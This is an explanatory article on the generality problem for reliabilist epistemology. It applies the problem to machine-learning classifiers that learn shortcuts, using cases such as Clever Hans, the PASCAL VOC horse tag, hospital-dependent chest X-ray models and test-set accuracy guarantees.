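# The generality problem for reliabilism and classifiers that learn shortcuts

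## What is the generality problem for reliabilism?

Process reliabilism is a theory in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. The generality problem is an objection to this theory. Any process that produces a belief is of many kinds at once, and those kinds have different success rates, so the theory doesn't determine whether the belief is justified until someone settles which kind counts. Philosophers developed the objection using beliefs that people form by seeing, remembering and reasoning. It also applies to beliefs based on the output of a program that sorts photographs or medical scans, and there engineers can measure the success rates. The same program can be right 95% of the time on one collection of images and no better than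 chance on another.

### Goldman's theory

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the theory its standard form in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He wanted to state when a belief is justified without using terms such as "warranted" or "has good grounds", which themselves need explaining. He observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often go wrong, and the beliefs they produce strike most people as unjustified. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly get things right, and the beliefs they produce strike most people as justified. Goldman proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. The proposal also fits judgments of degree. Someone who has had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpsed it from far away, and close, leisurely looking leads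 to fewer mistakes.

Reliability in this sense need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman left the required success rate vague because he thought the ordinary idea of justification is also vague on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the rate well above 50%. Goldman set a weaker reliability requirement for processes that start from earlier beliefs, such as inference. They should usually produce true beliefs when the earlier beliefs are true, and the earlier beliefs should themselves be justified.

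Under reliabilism, a belief can be justified if the process behind it is reliable, even if the believer does not know this and cannot defend the belief. That makes the theory attractive for beliefs that rest on computer programs, since few users could explain how such a program works. It also means that justification depends entirely on the process's success rate.

A success rate needs more than one case, however. When a woman looks at a tree and forms a belief about it, a particular sequence of events runs from her eyes through her brain. That sequence happens once and produces one belief, which is either true or false. As Alston (1995) observed in *How to Think about Reliability*, a single occurrence has no success rate. Philosophers call the one-off sequence a process token. A process type is a repeatable kind of process, such as forming a belief by sight, and can have many tokens. Only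 a type can have a property like producing truths 80% of the time, so Goldman defined a process as a procedure that maps inputs to outputs, which is a type.

Because the token process causes the belief but the success rate belongs to the type, a reliabilist has to name the relevant type, the one whose reliability decides whether the belief is justified. Goldman saw this difficulty. He remarked that people ordinarily think of processes in broad terms, and admitted that he could not give a precise account of how they do it.

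### One maple tree, many process types

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, turned that admission into a full-scale attack. Their example is deliberately dull. Smith has good eyesight and knows the common trees. One sunny afternoon she looks out of a window, sees a maple in plain view, and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Her belief is justified if any belief is. Reliabilists can agree only if the process behind it is reliable, and Smith's one act of looking is a token of all these types:

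- Forming a belief by sight, which seems fairly reliable.
- Judging that a maple is near on the basis of a characteristically maple-like visual experience, which seems much more reliable.
- Classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, whose success presumably depends on who is judging and which trees grow nearby.
- Identifying the species of a tree that stands behind a solid obstruction, which is generally hopeless. Smith's token belongs here too, because a window pane is solid. It just happens to be transparent.

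The list has no end. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, a recent survey of the debate, Beddor (2026) adds forming a belief about a maple by sight while wearing clean Converse shoes. All of these descriptions are true of what Smith did. Even a complete neuroscientific record of what happened in her visual system would not settle which features of the process define the type.

If we pick one of the reliable types because everyone already knows that Smith's belief is justified, we are choosing the type to match the verdict. Jack Lyons, a reliabilist who offers his own solution to the problem, concedes in *Algorithm and Parameters* that an explanation reached by such cherry-picking is worthless.

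Conee and Feldman therefore set three conditions on any rule for finding the relevant type, the first of which is that it must be principled. They compare an unprincipled rule to a theory that "the suitable type" of horse wins races. If the theory's defenders decide which type is suitable case by case, after seeing which horse has won, they have explained nothing. A principled rule may still be vague, and it need not identify a type where there is no fact about whether a belief is justified.

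The rule must also give defensible verdicts, which a principled rule can fail to do. For example, someone could stipulate that the relevant type is always the broadest one available, "forming a belief". That rule picks out one type for every token, but it makes all beliefs equally justified.

Finally, the rule must stay true to reliabilism. Suppose a philosopher recognises just two relevant types, belief based on adequate evidence and belief based on inadequate evidence. The verdicts might be excellent, but the quality of the evidence alone would determine them, and referring to processes would add nothing. Anyone who proposes to judge a computer program only on the cases in which it "has good reasons" for its answer faces the same problem.

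Conee and Feldman concluded that no existing proposal met all three conditions and that the theory looked hopeless. Reliabilists have since answered with rules drawn from everyday speech, psychology and statistics. Beddor says it is still disputed whether these replies succeed.

### The second choice: which situations count

Conee and Feldman list "a second necessary task" for reliabilists, which is to specify the situations over which a process type's successes and failures count. This set of situations is the range of evaluation. Let *r*(*T*, *R*) be the share of true beliefs among all the beliefs that a process of type *T* produces, or would produce, in the situations in *R*. The rate *r* has a value only once both *T* and *R* are specified. Together they fix a reference class, which is the class of cases to which a success rate is relative.

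Alston shows why the second blank matters. A thermometer fresh from the assembly line can be reliable although nobody has used it, so the count has to include uses that would occur as well as past ones. Yet it cannot include every conceivable use. A thermometer can be reliable even though it would give a wrong reading on the sun, and so can human eyesight, even though it would score badly in a laboratory full of holograms and convincing fakes. Alston settled on a wide range of situations "of the sort we typically encounter", and accepted that the boundary would be rough and would shift as technology and culture change.

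Conee and Feldman accept that answer for the sake of argument, but doubt it in a footnote. They ask whether "we" means all of humanity or all sentient life, and whether fatigue and intoxication are typical. People may also perceive unusually well in rare emergencies, and it would be odd if the rarity of emergencies counted against what they see. Reliabilists also disagree about which environment matters. Lyons imagines a process that yields mostly true beliefs beside some rocks but fails a few feet away, and asks whether it counts as reliable beside the rocks. He lists rival views of the relevant environment: the one the believer is in, the one the process was designed for, or a range of possible worlds. He then sets the question aside as separate from the generality problem, which he takes to concern only types.

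The two choices are distinct, but they can trade places. Take the light in which Smith sees the tree. One philosopher might hold the type fixed as "vision" and count only situations with good light. Another might hold the range fixed and narrow the type to "vision in good light". They end up counting the same beliefs and arrive at the same rate. In symbols, if *C* is a condition such as good light, and *T*-in-*C* is the narrower type,

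*r*(*T*, situations in *R* where *C* holds) = *r*(*T*-in-*C*, *R*).

Alston notes that critics such as Feldman count lighting and distance as part of the belief-forming process. But Goldman, with some hesitation, limited processes to events inside the believer's nervous system, so the lighting has to be treated as part of the situation.

Narrowing the type and restricting the range of conditions are not always interchangeable. If Goldman's restriction is right, a reliabilist may use facts outside the head to restrict the range but not to narrow the type. And some differences between types remain however tightly one restricts the range. Conee and Feldman recall Feldman's case of a person who sees something on a distant hill and believes both that it is an animal and that it is a mountain goat. The first belief may well be better justified. Both come from the same glance in the same conditions,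 so no restriction on the conditions will separate them.

### What a classifier is, and what its accuracy measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. The input might be a photograph of a tree, and the list might be maple, oak, elm and beech. Programmers usually collect training data, which are example photographs with the correct labels, instead of writing rules for telling the species apart. A learning procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those labels. The program comes to depend on certain features of the input. A feature is any property of the input that can influence the output, such as the outline of a leaf, the colour of the bark or the brightness of the sky.

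A program could memorise its training examples, so developers hold back some labelled examples as a test set. The classifier's accuracy is the share of the test set that it labels correctly. If it gets 940 of 1,000 test photographs right, its accuracy is 94%. Developers usually draw the test examples from the same source as the training examples. The probabilities of drawing each kind of example from that source make up the test distribution. The 94% is an estimate of how often the classifier would be right on further examples from this distribution.

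Suppose a hiker photographs a tree, reads "maple" on her phone and believes it. The classifier's accuracy looks like the number a reliabilist needs. According to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), when someone forms beliefs from a model's output, the probability of a true belief equals the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". This is correct, but it leaves open which situations are relevant.

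Philosophers who apply reliabilism to algorithms, under the name computational reliabilism, also leave open which cases count towards reliability. *Beyond transparency* (2025) adopts Alston's phrase "an appropriate range of cases". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) is more definite, specifying the kinds of cases in which people use the system for its task. The choice of cases matters in practice when a doctor and a diagnostic program disagree and someone proposes to defer to whichever is more reliable. As *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out, one can assess reliability at many levels, and the comparison may give a different result at each.

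The same choice of type arises when a belief is based on a classifier's output. Imagine that 100 of the 1,000 test photographs show maples. The program outputs "maple" 120 times and is right in 80 of those cases; it outputs some other species 880 times and is right in 860. Believing whatever the program outputs has a success rate of 94%, but believing it when it outputs "maple" has a success rate of 67%. Only the type differs between the two calculations, and the hiker's belief is a token of both types.

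Still, when people ask whether to judge a classifier on its test set, on the inputs it meets in use or on all inputs, they are in the first place asking about the range. The program stays as it is, and so does the user's habit of believing it. What varies is the collection of cases over which someone counts. There are three main candidates:

- **The test distribution.** For the tree program this might be summer photographs from one botanical garden, where the developers gathered their examples.
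- **The deployment population**, meaning the inputs the classifier receives where people actually use it. Hikers may photograph mostly woodland trees, often in poor light.
- **Plausible inputs**, meaning those that could realistically occur for the task, whether or not this classifier will ever meet them. A bare maple in snow belongs here even if every user stays at home in winter. A narrower version counts only the plausible inputs that resemble the one at hand.

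Each of these can also be restated as a type. Instead of counting only summer photographs from the garden, a developer can define the type as "believing the program about a summer photograph from the garden". The figure will be the same, so the rewording does not justify the choice.

A poorly chosen reference class can lead to trivial reliability or trivial unreliability. If a developer counts only the photographs that the program labelled correctly, even a program that guesses at random scores 100%. If the developer instead counts every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like static and show no tree, every tree classifier fails almost completely.

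Both have forerunners in the older debate. In a passage that Alston quotes, Feldman warned that very narrow types lead to a "Single Case Problem", in which a type has one instance and is perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable depending on how that instance turned out. Very broad types lead to a "No-Distinction Problem", in which good and bad beliefs receive the same rating. Alston thought he could solve the first problem by treating reliability as a disposition, so that the rate depends on what would happen in many cases rather than on the single case that occurred. This keeps one outcome from determining the rate, but anyone can still choose a favourable set of hypothetical cases, and a developer can do that as easily with imagined photographs as with real ones.

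The choice among the three candidates matters more for some classifiers than for others. If the tree program did equally well in the garden, in the woods and in the snow, a reliabilist could leave the range unspecified. But classifiers that have learned shortcuts, the source of what researchers call Clever Hans cases, can have very different success rates on the three, so the reliabilist has to specify the range.

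## How does a shortcut change a classifier's measured accuracy?

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. When his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him a sum, Hans tapped out the answer with his hoof, and he was usually right. He could also answer strangers when von Osten was away, which made a deliberate trick unlikely. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his findings in 1907, tested Hans on questions whose answers nobody present knew.

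In one experiment von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to tap out the total. Neither man had heard the other's number, so neither knew the answer. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. Pfungst repeated each sum when the questioners knew the total, and Hans got 29 right. Pfungst also held up cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the right number 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time if he hadn't.

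Pfungst spotted the cue. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, they raised their heads a little, usually without knowing it, and he stopped. If Hans could not see the questioner, he could not answer. He used the same method in both conditions of the whispering experiment, but his success rate was 94% when the questioner knew the answer and 10% when the questioner did not.

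Machine learning researchers call it a Clever Hans case, after the horse, when a system gives right answers by using a cue other than the one its users assumed. When the system is a classifier, the cue is usually a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings where the task is the same.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces shortcuts to two sources. Some come from the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water than other birds, so a program can often identify one from the background of a photograph. Others come from how people collect data, as when every waterbird picture in a collection happens to carry a photographer's signature. In both cases the training procedure receives only images and labels, which don't specify that the bird is what matters. The background is also often easier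 to learn than the bird.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

The best-known example in image recognition also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues studied two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs used to compare image recognition programs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both did very well on test photographs of horses, cars, trains and people.

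To find out what the two classifiers were using, the researchers divided each classifier's output score among the pixels of the image, which produced a map of the regions that contributed most. For a horse photograph, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The tags were distinctive of horse pictures, and nobody had noticed them because nobody looks through thousands of images one by one.

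Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited individual photographs. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output switched from "car" to "horse". Because the edits changed only the tag, the results are good evidence that the tag caused the output. An ordinary test could not have provided this evidence, since the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

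The tag cannot explain all the classifier's success, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. When the researchers grouped the maps for all the horse pictures, they found four patterns. Two centred on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. A third centred on the horse and rider, and the fourth on wooden hurdles and other equipment found at riding events. The classifier's accuracy on horses therefore averages over several ways of reaching the answer, and some of them would work much better than others on photographs taken on a farm.

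The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers padded the edges of rectangular ones. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, because the edges showed sky, and the network learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers missed this shortcut when they inspected the maps by eye and found it only with the automatic grouping.

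### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Editing single pictures can reveal a shortcut, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured the loss of accuracy by testing classifiers on X-rays from different hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained three neural networks to detect pneumonia, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing these networks.

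The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. All the figures below come from images that were not used to train the networks.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
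|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images pooled from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Surprisingly, the pooled score was higher than its score on the same images from either source alone, which was 0.733 for NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai.

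This happened because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images. When a sick patient in the pooled set is paired with a healthy one, the sick patient is usually from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A program that can tell the hospitals apart can rank such a pair correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set. They also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

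This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the hospitals differed in other ways too. Most Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients, and Mount Sinai cases were more readily labeled as pneumonia. So the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Making the hospital more informative raised the score on the pooled test and lowered it in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough, because only 39 of the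 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be due to chance.

AUC measures ranking, whereas a reliabilist wants to know how many of the resulting beliefs are true. Zech and colleagues also reported accuracy, after setting each network's cut-off score low enough to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. At that setting, the network trained on both sources correctly classified 73% of the pooled images and 24% of the Indiana images. Nearly all the Indiana errors were false alarms. Someone who believed the network's outputs there would have been right 99.9% of the time when it output "no pneumonia" and 1.3% of the time when it output "pneumonia". Much of this comes from the cut-off and the rarity of pneumonia in Indiana, so the fall in accuracy from 73% to 24% does not measure the effect of the shortcut alone.

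Two years later, many groups were training classifiers to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They often took positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied the consequences in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using two collections of X-rays. The first was a typical training collection that combined COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites with negative images from the NIH. The second came from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, and its positive and negative images came from more similar sources.

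DeGrave and colleagues found that a network trained on the first collection had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from that collection and 0.76 on the Spanish ones. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. A network trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first collection. To check whether the two collections defined COVID-19 differently, the researchers relabelled the Spanish images so that a case counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The gap remained after this change.

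They also swapped the left and right markers between a COVID-positive image and a COVID-negative one. With the marker from the positive image, the network's estimated probability that the healthy patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

Testing at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from the other patients in both collections, and that the networks used this difference. This shortcut also helps in Spain, so even the score of 0.76 partly reflects it. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease in the lungs.

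### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The same pattern appears in newer experiments on text, sound and medical images. Several also control more tightly what changes between the two measurements.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training text classifiers. Ordinary training pools all the examples and minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimisation keeps the examples in separate groups and penalises the classifier for using features whose relation to the label changes between groups. For example, if a cue predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one group and 70% in another, the penalty discourages its use.

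In one task, classifiers predicted whether readers had found an Amazon book review helpful. The researchers inserted an artificial word throughout each review. In training, the word matched the correct label for 70% of the reviews in one group and 90% in the other. They then tested the classifiers on reviews where the word always matched the wrong label. They also corrupted a fifth of the labels, which made the real text less predictive of the label.

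The classifier from ordinary training was right 81.4% of the time when the inserted word was helpful and 11.7% of the time when it was misleading. A program that followed the word and ignored the review would have scored about 80% on the training reviews and zero on the misleading ones, so the classifier behaved much like that program. A classifier trained with invariant risk minimisation scored 75.8% when the word was helpful and 67.2% when it was misleading.

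Grunenwald and colleagues ran nine such comparisons, using three collections of text and three ways of creating the shortcut. Ordinary training produced the more accurate classifier in all nine while the shortcut worked, by 2 to 12 percentage points, and the less accurate one in all nine when the shortcut was reversed, by 7 to 58 points. Anyone who chose between the methods by accuracy on held-out examples from the training source would have picked the more fragile classifier every time.

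Another of their experiments used the names of real actors. They added "Morgan Freeman" mostly to positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly to negative ones, then tested each new review in three versions. The classifier from ordinary training correctly classified 76% of the unaltered reviews, 87% of those with the expected name and 57% of those with the opposite name. The classifier from invariant risk minimisation with a strong penalty scored between 67% and 73% on all three versions. When the three versions were pooled, however, ordinary training was more accurate, at 74% to 70%. Which classifier was more accurate therefore depended on how many of the test reviews contained the misleading name.

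Shortcuts can arise from sounds that naturally occur together in recordings, without anyone inserting them. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained a classifier to recognise the sound of liquid from clips in which a woman was also speaking. They then tested it on new liquid clips with and without a woman speaking, keeping the clips of all other sounds the same. Their metric averages the success rates on the target sound and on everything else, so guessing scores about 0.5. The classifier's score fell from 0.847 to 0.579 when the speech was missing. Removing the accompanying sound also lowered the scores for birds recorded with wind (0.889 to 0.713), cars with male speech (0.897 to 0.767) and applause with laughter (0.943 to 0.868).

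For the fifth pair, dogs and clocks, removing the clock made no real difference (0.791 with it and 0.797 without). The cue was available, but the classifier had not come to depend on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found something similar in text. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They then edited out suspicious cues while preserving the meaning. Of ten cues that predicted labels in the data, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six. Working out how a classifier will do elsewhere therefore requires testing it, because a list of the correlations in its training set is not enough.

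In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained networks to detect cancer in tissue slides from three hospitals and tested them on slides from a fourth. Hospitals stain and prepare slides differently, which gives a network plenty of cues that won't carry over to a new hospital. Accuracy with ordinary training fell from 95.2% to 78.3%. The paper also tests a generative classifier, which learns what slides with each label look like and then picks the label that makes a new slide most probable. Its accuracy fell less, from 98.3% to 90.8%. Everything that differs between hospitals changed at once, so the fall cannot be attributed to a particular cue.

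Li and colleagues also used a collection of bird pictures in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The ordinary network was right 88.8% of the time on pictures like those in training, but only 32.2% of the time on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. The researchers found the second figure by counting a subset of the pictures separately, without needing a new hospital or an altered image.

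A classifier can also keep most of its accuracy at new hospitals. *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model* describes a program that sorts images of the larynx into low and high risk. Its accuracy was 90% on images from its original source, 85% on images from Greece and 88% on images from Spain. The corresponding differences in AUC were not statistically significant.

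The models in these recent studies are mostly small. Grunenwald and colleagues, for instance, trained only the last layer of a compact language model. These results show that ordinary training still produces classifiers that depend on shortcuts, but not how often the largest general-purpose models depend on them.

### The marker classifier

The effect of a shortcut is easier to see in an invented example, because real classifiers combine many features and real hospitals differ in many ways. In this one, a classifier receives chest X-rays and outputs "diseased" or "healthy". Some scanners print a small marker in the corner of the image. The classifier outputs "diseased" if the marker is there and "healthy" if it isn't, regardless of what else is in the image.

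Let *p* be the share of patients who have the disease, *a* the share of diseased patients whose image has the marker, and *b* the share of healthy patients whose image has it. The classifier is right about diseased patients with a marker and healthy patients without one, so

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

Suppose half the patients at each of three hospitals have the disease, so that *p* = 0.5. Hospital A uses the scanner with the marker for its sickest patients. Hospital B assigns patients to scanners at random. Hospital C uses the scanner with the marker for routine check-ups and sends people with symptoms to a different scanner.

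| Hospital | Diseased patients with marker (*a*) | Healthy patients with marker (*b*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 95% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 50% |
| C | 5% | 95% | 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 5% |

Among 1,000 patients at hospital A, the classifier correctly labels 475 of the 500 who are diseased and 475 of the 500 who are healthy. At hospital B, the marker carries no information about the disease, so the classifier does no better than chance. At hospital C, the marker is misleading, much like the inserted word in the altered Amazon reviews, and the classifier correctly labels only 25 patients in each group. The program and the disease are the same at all three hospitals, and only the relation between the marker and the disease differs.

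The numbers avoid two complications that affected the pneumonia network in Indiana. First, "diseased" and "healthy" outputs are equally trustworthy within each hospital. At hospital A, for instance, 475 of the 500 images with the marker belong to diseased patients, so a belief based on a "diseased" output is true 95% of the time, and the same holds for "healthy". Judging the two outputs separately would therefore not change the success rate. Second, the accuracy doesn't depend on how common the disease is, because *a* equals 1 − *b* at each hospital and the formula reduces to *a* whatever the value of *p*.

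If a test set contains patients from all three hospitals, the classifier's measured accuracy is the average of 95%, 50% and 5%, weighted by each hospital's share of the patients. A developer who draws half the patients from A and half from C will measure 50%, the same as at hospital B, even though the classifier is nearly always right about patients from A and nearly always wrong about those from C.

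## Does accuracy on the test distribution fix reliability?

The simplest way to decide which cases count is to define a classifier's reliability as its accuracy on the test distribution. This gives the reliabilist a definite class of cases and a number. Developers can draw a random sample from the distribution, count the errors and calculate how far the sample's error rate is likely to be from the true rate. They can't do this for Alston's range of situations "of the sort we typically encounter", which has a rough boundary and offers no way to draw a random sample.

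### The guarantee for a fixed classifier

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, define a classifier's accuracy as the probability that it correctly labels an example drawn at random from a distribution *P*. The share of correct labels among *N* test examples from *P* is an estimate of this true accuracy. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. For a classifier that no longer changes, and any margin *e*,

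probability that measured and true accuracy differ by at least *e* ≤ 2 exp(−2*Ne*²),

where exp(*x*) is 2.718... raised to the power *x*. With 10,000 test examples and a margin of two percentage points, *N* = 10,000 and *e* = 0.02, so 2*Ne*² = 8 and the bound is 2 exp(−8), or about 0.0007. A developer who is about to run such a test has less than one chance in a thousand of getting a figure that is two or more points off. With 1,000 examples the same margin gives a bound of 0.90, which is useless, but a margin of five points gives 0.013.

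The formula has no term for how the classifier works, so it holds even for a network that nobody understands. This suits reliabilism. Because developers set the test examples aside before training, they can't pick the ones that the finished classifier gets right.

The guarantee holds only if the developer draws the examples independently and at random from one distribution and does not use them to choose the classifier. Suppose a developer tests 100 programs on the same 100 images, and each program guesses at random between two equally common labels. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best score will probably be a little over 60%. Grote and colleagues conclude that a developer can use a test set only once.

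*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. It measures certified robustness, the number of inputs for which small changes provably cannot alter the output. For networks trained on handwritten digits, scores on one test set closely matched scores on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For networks trained on the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, so a developer who picked the best seed on the first test set might gain little on the second.

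The guarantee also lapses when the distribution changes, and the distribution depends on the model's settings as well as the inputs. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines a method that outputs a set of possible answers instead of one. Developers use sample questions to adjust the size of the set so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate. On one collection of questions, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time, averaged over eight language models, when each model kept the settings used during the adjustment. With different settings for numerical precision and randomness, the average fell to 63.9%. On another collection, it fell from 91.2% to 82.7%.

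### Shared shortcuts and favourable test sets

A shortcut can mislead people even when every condition holds. When developers split a dataset at random into training and test sets, both contain the shortcut. A test on 10,000 images from hospital A would establish almost beyond doubt that the marker classifier is 95% accurate on that hospital's images, and testing another million of them would make the estimate more precise but not lower it.

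Beliefs based on the classifier at hospital A are true 95% of the time, so a defender can fairly reply that they meet all that reliabilism requires. But if the test distribution fixes the classifier's reliability wherever people use it, a doctor who relies on it at hospital C also has justified beliefs, even though 95% of them are false.

The defender could restrict the claim to inputs from the test distribution. However, the same X-ray could have come from either hospital, so we can't tell from its pixels which distribution it belongs to. That depends on where and how it was taken. The defender is then counting the cases at the place of use, which is a different choice of range.

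A method can also be reliable for trivial reasons. About 1% of the NIH chest X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study showed pneumonia, so a program that ignored the image and always output "no pneumonia" would be about 99% accurate on them. A developer could confirm this with a random sample. The same program would be 66% accurate on the Mount Sinai images. A developer could therefore make a poor method look reliable by choosing which hospital's images to test it on.

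The rule can also give different answers for the same program. Two companies could test identical copies on different collections and measure accuracies of 95% and 60%. It would be odd if the justification of a doctor's belief depended on which company had supplied the copy. A defender may reply that a proper test distribution must represent the patients doctors will see. This is good advice, but it means that the patients determine the program's reliability and the test distribution only helps us estimate it.

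### Classifiers with equal scores

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe another way test accuracy can mislead in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out examples, much as many pairs of numbers solve *x* + *y* = 10. If developers select only for test accuracy, arbitrary details of training determine which of these classifiers they get.

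D'Amour and colleagues tested systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They varied choices that left the test score about the same, such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour on specially chosen inputs, such as altered images or data from one group of patients. The classifiers' results on these tests varied in every application. Even classifiers that differed only in their seed could have learned different shortcuts.

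They distinguish underspecification from cases where the best possible test score requires the shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous. If the training and test photographs include the ink, a classifier that ignores it gives up useful information and scores lower. With underspecification, a classifier that ignores the shortcut may score as well as one that uses it, so the developer can't tell from the score which one training has produced.

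*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained four small network designs, each with 30 different seeds, on data where a shortcut agreed with the correct label 90% of the time. All the networks became nearly perfect on examples where the shortcut worked. Among the two-layer networks, 16 of 30 in one design and 23 of 30 in the other also learned to classify examples where it failed. The other two-layer networks and all but one of the single-layer networks continued to get nearly all of those examples wrong.

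Both kinds of network would score about 99% on a test set containing only examples where the shortcut works. If the shortcut failed on a tenth of the test examples, as in training, the network that relies on it would score roughly 90% and the other roughly 99%, and a developer would notice the gap. Underspecification is therefore hardest to detect when the shortcut never fails in the collected data, as in many of the COVID-19 X-ray collections.

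Equally accurate classifiers can also differ systematically. Li and colleagues compared generative classifiers with ordinary ones on two image collections where the mix of subgroups within each class changes between training and the second test. Among classifiers equally accurate on the original mix, the generative ones did better on the new mix, especially in one of the collections.

"Believing this program" and "believing a program trained in this way" are different process types, and the finite-sample guarantee covers only the first. Testing one program on more images improves the reliability estimate for that program but not for the training method. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical imaging methods, assuming that a method's score varies by about one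 percentage point from one training seed to another. Under that assumption, a one-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better than another, however large the test set. The assumed variation comes from studies with a few hundred images each, so it may be too high for larger collections.

If reliability is test accuracy, then two classifiers with the same test accuracy are equally reliable, even on inputs that one nearly always gets right and the other nearly always gets wrong.

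### Goodman's puzzle

Nelson Goodman described a more general form of this difficulty in 1955. Suppose that every emerald examined before a time *t* is green. Goodman defined an emerald as "grue" if it is first examined before *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is then both green and grue, so the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colors for any emerald first examined after *t*. Goodman asked why we may project "green" to new cases but not "grue".

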